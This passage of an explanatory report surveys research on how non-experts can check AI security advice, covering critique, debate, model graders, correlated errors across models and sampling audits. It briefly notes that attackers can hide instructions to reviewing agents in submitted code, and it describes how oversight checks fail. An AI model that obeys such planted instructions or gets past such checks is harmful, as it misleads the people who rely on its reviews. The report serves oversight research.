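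In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also had GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took each claim they confirmed as support for GPT-4's conclusion. The clinic's technician could make the same mistake after confirming everything the model said about Apache.

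*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who have a model build software they can't reliably check. There doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment on security advice.

### Critique

In critique, one model answers a question, another lists faults in the answer, and a person decides which are real. This could help when the answer is an all-clear, because it gives the person specific problems to check instead of a general claim that nothing is wrong. When the clinic's manager asked about the firewall, a critic might have objected that the rules cover only IPv4. The manager could then have asked the internet provider whether the server also has an IPv6 address, which is much easier to answer than whether the server is safe.

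*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

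CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. In one of the paper's examples, the "/safedir" task from the study by Perry and colleagues, the code had to open files from one folder only. CriticGPT pointed out that checking how the file path begins is insecure and recommended a safer method.

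Critic models also report bugs that don't exist. Longer critiques listed more real faults, but also more imaginary ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and included fewer invented or trivial faults than CriticGPT did by itself. They improved the list mainly by deleting items, which takes programming knowledge. An operator without that knowledge can only investigate every objection or ignore them all.

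Critique seems to help outside programming too. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, people who read its objection found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater judged only 6% of "flawless" answers to be that seriously flawed. But the programs in the experiment were short, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread across many lines, such as mruby's mismatch between its compiler and its virtual machine.

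Cloudflare uses critique in its own security audits. Some of its agents attack the code, others try to disprove each finding, and only the findings that survive go into the report. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a flaw that all the attacking agents missed. An operator who asks for objections to an all-clear and gets none faces the same problem, because "I found no faults" is another claim of absence.

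### Debate

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers for a fixed number of rounds, each reading what the other argued in the previous round. A judge who knows less than either model then picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, assuming that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between models using questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, the "consultant", that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time.

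| Correct answers | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants, which argue without an opponent, led to less accurate ones. This suggests that an opponent offers some protection against persuasive wrong answers.

But the judges had help that most operators lack. A program marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Without these marks, a debater could have invented a different story to support the wrong answer. The human judges had also practised for weeks, and the researchers kept 21 of the original 30, partly based on the quality of their explanations.

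Comparing debate with a consultant also makes debate look better than comparing it with an everyday chatbot would, since a chatbot normally gives the answer it rates most likely. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges more than reading such an answer from a current model.

A newer experiment did not use the story or the marked quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single consultant left it about the same (51% before, 49% after).

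The rise was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply 53 correct judges out of 92, and guessing would produce about 46. Some judges may have given up a false belief and then guessed, which would also move accuracy towards 50% and could account for about half of the improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help.

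Models did not reliably benefit as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

Operators usually ask a question because they are unsure of the answer, and debate may help least in that situation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models argued for true and false claims with equal success when listeners started with little confidence. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when listeners were already confident of the truth.

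Supervision also gets harder as the gap in ability between judge and model widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

### Models as graders of patches

The 1Password study of model-written patches also tested models as checkers. Mierczuk and colleagues had the model that wrote a patch grade it in a fresh session, had the other company's model grade it too, and averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin, citing the paper's figures, the automatic grade matched the researchers' judgement 65.9% of the time.

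The 65.9% figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary patches. The researchers had a person review the patches on which the two models disagreed, and if the figure comes mostly from those, it describes the hard cases.

The result for Copy Fail, the Linux flaw, is worse. According to flyingpenguin, the graders noticed the maintainers' error in only 24 of the 248 patches that repeated it, or just under 10%. The answer key contained the same error, so this rate doesn't show how often a model would notice it without that key. But the graders, two frontier models, rarely questioned the wrong key even though they were given the faulty code. The researchers found all 248 patches by comparing them with the corrected fix, without using a model.

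Grading is much easier with a correct answer key. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether reported findings matched a known vulnerability, a task closer to marking an exam than to reviewing code. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model graded 115 patches for bugs in Google's internal code, using a rubric for what a correct fix had to do. All the patches had already passed the test that the unpatched code failed. On the 70% of patches where human raters were unanimous, 94% of the model's rejections were right, but only 80% of its approvals were. An operator therefore has more reason to trust a rejection than an approval.

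### Models that trust an all-clear

Many organizations already run a static analyser, a program that inspects code for flaws without executing it, and could give its output to a model. The main experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, tested how errors in that output affect a model's judgment. The researchers asked models to judge vulnerable and repaired versions of functions written in C and C++. They included notes from their own analyser and falsified some of them. One false note described line 12 as checking a value before the program used it, but that line only ended the function.

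The model deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when the notes falsely claimed that the missing check existed. False notes also lowered the rate for four of seven other models, by between 13 and 19 percentage points.

When the notes instead raised a false alarm, claiming that a repaired function still lacked its check, none of the 11 model configurations became significantly less accurate, and deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. The warning apparently led deepseek-chat to look at the right line, where it found the check. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

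The model could have caught more of the false assurances, but it mostly hadn't checked them against the code. When the researchers asked it, in a separate request, to check each claim this way, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were also misled mainly by verdicts of "harmless", but they seem to have noticed the warning signs without objecting.

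Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop the idea, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. Checking the claims in a separate request, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on another set of new functions. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

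An operator can copy this method without knowing any security. They can open a new conversation for each claim, paste in the claim and the relevant settings, and ask which line supports it, rather than asking whether the whole answer is right. The evidence for this is limited because the models judged isolated functions, the researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and the tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

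### Errors that models share

Suppose Model A and Model B each miss 30% of the errors in the answers they check. If their misses are independent, B misses 30% of the errors that A missed, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of all errors get past both. If B misses 80% of the errors that A missed, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% get past both. For every 100 errors, adding B catches 21 more in the first case and 6 more in the second.

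Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ√[p(1−p) × q(1−q)]

For two models that each miss 30%, this is 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

| Correlation *ρ* | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Errors that get past both |
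|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 30% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 14% |
| 0.39 | 57% | 17% |
| 0.71 | 80% | 24% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100% | 30% |

The 0.25 is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues measured in the text answers of 15 open-weight models judging whether statements were true. The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured how often nine model judges made errors on the same items. On those figures, the 24% case is pessimistic and a second model is worth having. But neither study was about security, and the correlation may be higher for errors that are hard for every model to detect.

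Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using the models' internal activity instead of their text. With one method of reading that activity, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different family.

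*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely than weak models to give the same wrong answer. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as k / [1 + (k−1)ρ] independent judges. For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would carry less information than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item.

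A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a model that disagrees with the majority may have the correct answer. Disagreement is therefore more useful as a warning that the answer needs checking than as a way to choose one. If one of three models disagrees, an operator should find somebody who can settle the question rather than side with the majority.

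*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes a stronger version of this rule, in which several agents, ideally based on different models, replace human reviewers and must all approve a change. This is a sensible use of disagreement, although each added reviewer brings more false objections. The paper acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agents in the submitted code. If all the agents read those instructions, several may be misled at once.

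Models can also make the same mistake because their user left the same information out of every prompt. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) describes blind spots common to the models it tested, and suggests giving the agents access to vulnerability feeds, lists of software components and notes on which data is sensitive. Ten models that read only the clinic's IPv4 rules could all correctly conclude that those rules block outsiders, even if outsiders can still get in over IPv6. For this sort of error, asking what information is missing makes more sense than asking whether the answer is right.

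The manager can also check whether a model contradicts itself, which needs no expertise. They can ask it in one conversation whether it is true that outsiders can reach the server, and in another whether it is true that they can't. If the model says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues tested models with pairs of opposite statements like these, and the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' text answers had both accepted. It can't expose the rest, because at least one of the models was consistently wrong about each of them.

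### What the experiments had that a clinic lacks

Some researchers paid people for correct answers, while an operator who spends an hour finding an error may only get complaints about the delay. This is probably the least important difference. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy. In the second, some participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and the research they did still made them more confident in wrong answers.

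Time is a bigger problem. The reviewers in OpenAI's experiment took 50 minutes per program, and the human judging in the story debates took over a thousand hours. The freelancers took 20 minutes to check each answer. If the clinic's manager did the same for ten questions a week, the checking would take more than three hours a week.

An answer key is the hardest of these to replace. Researchers need one to find out whether a method works, and often to make it work. OpenAI also trained some critics only on programs without inserted bugs, and they did far worse in its automatic tests, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to look for. The debate judges knew that exactly one of two answers was correct, whereas a manager who hears two models argue about a firewall can't be sure that either has described it correctly. If the manager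 believes a model that wrongly says the firewall is safe, the clinic may not find out until somebody breaks in.

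## Borrowing expertise and measuring the model's errors

People usually learn whose advice to trust by seeing how it turns out. Someone who follows a bad restaurant tip finds out by the end of the meal, but when the dental clinic's manager believes the model's mistaken assurance that something is safe, there is no immediate consequence, so the model seems as reliable as before.

### Why experience teaches so little

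Suppose 5% of a model's all-clears are wrong, and each wrong one has a 10% chance per year of leading to a break-in that the clinic notices. After a year with no noticed break-in, the chance that a given all-clear was wrong falls only from 5% to 4.5%. After five such years, it is still 3%.

For most flaws, the chance of an attack is probably much lower than 10%. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, a summary of guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities tracked about 400 newly exploited ones, or roughly one for every hundred, though it can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

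False alarms don't correct themselves either. After the clinic's needless emergency upgrade, nobody breaks in, so the upgrade looks like a success.

Even automatic checks may miss a model's errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research on model-written repairs to files that describe how to set up servers and networks. A notable share of the repairs passed both the configuration checks and the security scan but left the weakness in place, so an operator would have seen the same results as after a correct repair.

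### Hiring somebody instead

Economists have long studied this difficulty. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer can't readily judge even afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) describes how the seller typically knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. A car owner can at least see whether the car runs after a repair, but a server runs equally well whether or not it has an unprotected second address.

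So the clinic has a similar problem if it pays a consultant or a managed security provider, a company that looks after its customers' security for a regular fee. The provider may do too little, for example by never checking the IPv6 address. It may also sell the clinic monitoring it doesn't need, or charge for reviews it never did.

All of this happens in other trades. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. In another, Austrian computer repair shops charged about €70 on average, but over 80% more when told that insurance would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

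Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested what keeps sellers honest by having 936 people trade in simulated markets where only the seller knew whether a buyer needed the cheap treatment or the expensive one. The markets worked much better under a liability rule, which required sellers to provide a treatment that solved the buyer's problem. It helped little to make sellers charge for the treatment they had provided, or to let buyers keep track of sellers they had dealt with before. Competition lowered prices, but without the other safeguards it also raised the rate of inadequate treatment from 53% to 73%.

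Liability is weaker outside the laboratory. The sellers in the experiment couldn't break the rule, whereas a clinic would have to show after a break-in that its provider had done a poor job. The break-in alone wouldn't prove this, because one can happen despite good work. Poor work may also never lead to a break-in. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that liability might work better in theory than in practice. Still, a contract can require things the clinic can check, such as a monthly list of every address the provider scanned.

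A chatbot's terms of use generally leave the user to bear the loss from a wrong answer. But the company behind it normally earns nothing from an upgrade the chatbot recommends, while a provider may earn a lot. Most of this research is about sellers who cheat, which isn't the main problem with a chatbot, but liability also gives an honest consultant a reason to look carefully before declaring a system safe.

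Reputation helps less than one might hope. In a study of American garages, mechanics charged about 37% less for a diagnosis if the customer seemed likely to come back, but the study found no sign that they did better repairs. Customers can judge a fee more easily than a repair. Security customers may likewise reward a provider, or a chatbot, for being cheap and pleasant to deal with.

The evidence on second opinions is mixed. They improved treatment in a laboratory market, but when the Swiss patient mentioned expecting another dentist's opinion, the rate of unnecessary recommendations fell only from 29% to 27%.

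Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss a theory in which agreement between experts is informative when a problem has countless possible solutions, because two experts who recommend the same one have almost certainly both done the work. This reasoning fails for the question "Are we safe?", because two careless consultants can both say yes. The clinic would do better to ask each consultant for the most serious weakness and a list of what they examined. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence still, since models share errors even when nobody has been careless.

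### Checking a random sample

The clinic can't look up how reliable its model is. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The error rate also depends on what the clinic asks. But the clinic can estimate the model's error rate on its own questions with a few days of an expert's time.

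The manager saves every answer, picks 60 at random and pays an expert to judge them. A manager who picked only suspicious answers would leave out the subtle errors. If the model's error rate is *p* and the expert recognizes every error, the chance of finding none in 60 answers is (1−p)^60, which is 4.6% for an error rate of 5%. So if the expert finds nothing wrong, the clinic can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

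Experts miss errors too. If this expert catches only a share *c* of them, the chance of finding none becomes (1−cp)^60, and the limit is higher. For *n* answers, the limit is about 3/(nc).

| Answers checked, none found wrong | Limit if the expert catches every error | Limit if the expert catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 150 | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

To estimate the expert's catch rate, the manager can slip in a few answers already known to be wrong. It also helps if the expert answers each question before reading the model's answer. The expert needs access to the clinic's systems, not just the text the manager gave the model.

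If the expert finds three errors among the 60 answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The uncertainty is much greater for one type of answer than for the whole sample. If only 15 of the 60 answers are all-clears and the expert finds all of them correct, the error rate for all-clears could still be as high as 18%. It therefore makes sense to include extra all-clears and count them separately.

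Any sample an organization can afford to check will provide little information about rare but disastrous errors. Suppose one answer in 500 contains an error that would expose patient records. A sample of 60 answers would include no such error 89% of the time, yet a clinic that asks ten questions a week would get about one a year.

Cost is the other constraint. At 20 minutes per answer and an assumed $150 an hour, reviewing 60 answers costs $3,000. Ten clinics that use the same model could each contribute 30 reviewed answers and lower the upper limit on the error rate to 1% for $1,500 each, but their shared average might not apply to a clinic with an unusual network.

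### Testing the model on flaws with known answers

1Password suggests that teams ask a model to patch vulnerabilities they have already fixed, then compare its patches with the known fixes and the software's expected behaviour. The clinic has no patches of its own, but its technician can run a simpler test by collecting 20 old Ubuntu security notices and asking the model whether particular software versions were affected. Half of the versions should be unaffected, so that a model can't get full marks by calling every version vulnerable.

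This needs hardly any judgement, because the supplier has published the answers. But the model may have learned them in training, so recent flaws make a fairer test. The answer key may also be wrong, as 1Password's researchers found with Copy Fail. And the questions cover only documented flaws, so a good score doesn't show that the model would notice an undiscovered one or a mistake in the clinic's own settings.

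Researchers can avoid the memory problem by creating new flaws. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software projects, plant vulnerabilities in them and write hidden tests that attack each one. The models being tested had to find and repair the flaws without being told where to look. The best combination of model and agent software succeeded on 28% of the 353 tasks, far below the rates for patching a flaw from a crash report, which gives the model a place to start. But planted flaws may differ from accidental ones, and a small organization couldn't easily build such a test.

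### Planting errors to test the operator

How many errors remain also depends on the share the manager catches. A colleague or the provider can measure that share by hiding wrong answers among the model's real ones, much as Bono did with phishing verdicts.

Suppose they mix 20 wrong answers with 80 right ones, and the manager rejects 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. The catch rate is 60% and the wrongful rejection rate is 10%, so the manager's judgement is helping. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

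The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the manager missed. If the manager caught six over the same period, there were probably about ten (6 / 0.6), and the manager missed four. But this assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to notice, and the manager catches only 20% of real errors, then there were about 30 real errors and the manager missed 24. The best errors to plant are therefore ones that an expert has found in the model's actual answers.

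People may also check more carefully when they know someone is testing them. Whoever plants the errors has to keep a list of them and correct each one before the manager acts on it, or the test itself could cause a break-in.

All these measurements go out of date. The heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). At ten questions a week, the clinic needs six weeks to collect 60 answers, and the provider may replace the model before it finishes.

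Results for one model don't apply to another, either. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports that when the security company Veracode tested 100 models, more than half wrote secure code 50–53% of the time, while GPT 5.5 came close to 70%. The technician's 20 questions are easy to repeat after every update. A drop from 18 correct answers to 16 could easily be chance, but a drop to 10 would be a good reason to stop and call for help.

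### Which answers to send to an expert

The arithmetic for an operator's own checking also applies to an expert's review. If an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and the expert catches half the errors, a $50 review is worth paying for only if a wrong answer would cost more than $5,000. By that standard, the clinic should send an expert a claim that patient records are safe, but not advice about the waiting-room printer, unless the printer gives access to the network that holds those records.

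When a model claims that something is vulnerable, the operator can ask for evidence before paying an expert. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends working on a finding only if it comes with a script that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an explanation of how untrusted input reaches a sensitive action. SRLabs sells code audits, so it benefits if people think expert time is scarce, but this rule would save its customers money.

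No script can support an all-clear in this way, so the expert should spend most of their time checking all-clears. Other good candidates for expert review are answers on which two models disagree, low severity ratings for systems that hold sensitive data, and advice that depends on a detail the operator can't confirm. One policy option in the GAO report is to require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI initiates. That is a sensible minimum, but it adds little if the person can't judge the action.

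1Password's researchers argued that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing it. This isn't true of problems in general, since checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. A bad patch can also be easy to reject, if the attack still works. But approving a patch means claiming that no other route of attack remains. A reviewer who understood the mruby flaw well enough to rule out every other route could have written the repair, which only changed a number.

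The argument is weaker for simple flaws. Tim Jarrett of Veracode told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection, while some other flaws have several routes of attack and need a person, more context or both. He suggested that 90% of the time, a person might only need to check that an automatic cross-check had passed. That would save a lot of work, but it would also let through wrong patches that pass their tests.

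Reviewers who don't fully understand a patch may judge it by how it is presented. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Models had written all the patches, and all passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that clearly explained the repair, preserved the original functions and looked easy to install. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two patches, and some switched to that one.

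For changes to sensitive code, such as logins and payments, SRLabs wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on the tool's output. An operator can at least ask for that explanation. If the reviewer just repeats the model's summary, the organization has paid for a review that adds no independent judgment.

### What government agencies advise

Official guidance for small organizations mostly tells them to verify AI output, without saying how someone without expertise could do so. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote a guide for small businesses with its New Zealand counterpart and a small-business association. The guide advises businesses to train staff to verify answers and to involve a person in high-stakes decisions. Its checklist includes the statement "I know where and how to fact-check the AI system's outputs".

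The guide's cautionary example is a lawyer who submitted invented cases to a court. The lawyer could have looked those cases up, but the clinic has no register that shows whether its firewall is safe. The guide also recommends that a qualified person review a customer chatbot's legal, medical or financial advice before anybody acts on it. The same reasoning applies to security advice, though the guide doesn't list it.

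Other guidance assumes that the organization has specialists. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's cyber agency (NCSC-NZ), suggests that senior leaders talk to "their cyber security team", which most organizations with under 50 employees don't have. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) is more helpful to them because it recommends that people with experience in either cybersecurity or the IT systems in question validate what an AI finds. The clinic's part-time technician would qualify because of their experience with its IT systems.

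The agencies agree most strongly on doing the basics first. According to Digital Watch, the UK's NCSC considers patching known flaws and controlling access more important for most organizations than looking for undiscovered flaws. It also warns that finding vulnerabilities can make security worse if nobody has a process for dealing with them. The Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) recommends updates, access control, staff awareness and regular reviews. This is good advice for an operator who can't judge a model's answers, because none of these measures depends on the model being right.

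### Shared help and uneven access

Organizations can get some help for free. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* (2026) directs smaller firms to the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit and to Early Warning, a service that can alert an organization to potential attacks. Its alerts give operators some of the feedback they otherwise lack, but the absence of an alert doesn't mean an organization is safe. The government also promotes Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections. Small organizations that obtain it can get free cyber insurance, which limits the damage from a model's wrong answer even if nobody notices the error.

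Organizations can also share experts. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine UK government organizations used AI to scan their public code, with help from national specialists. In a month, the teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. Other defences already covered some of the weaknesses found. The agents produced findings far faster than people could validate them, and in one team a person checked every line of the results. The case study doesn't give the cost of the experts' time, which was probably the larger expense. A group of clinics would find that expert help the hardest part to copy.

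Since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving their most advanced security models to key industries first, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Project Daybreak. But an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* says such models are "democratizing" the work of testing systems by attacking them.

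Similar abilities are spreading to other models. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never did. Attackers can use these models too, so wider access doesn't necessarily make a small organization safer.

Having a strong model also doesn't guarantee that an organization can act on its findings. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), security providers said that progress was far from even and that many businesses still struggled to fix flaws quickly. These providers sell help with fixing flaws, and their customers include companies with boards and security budgets. If those companies are struggling, a clinic that has a technician for a few hours a month is unlikely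 to be doing better.
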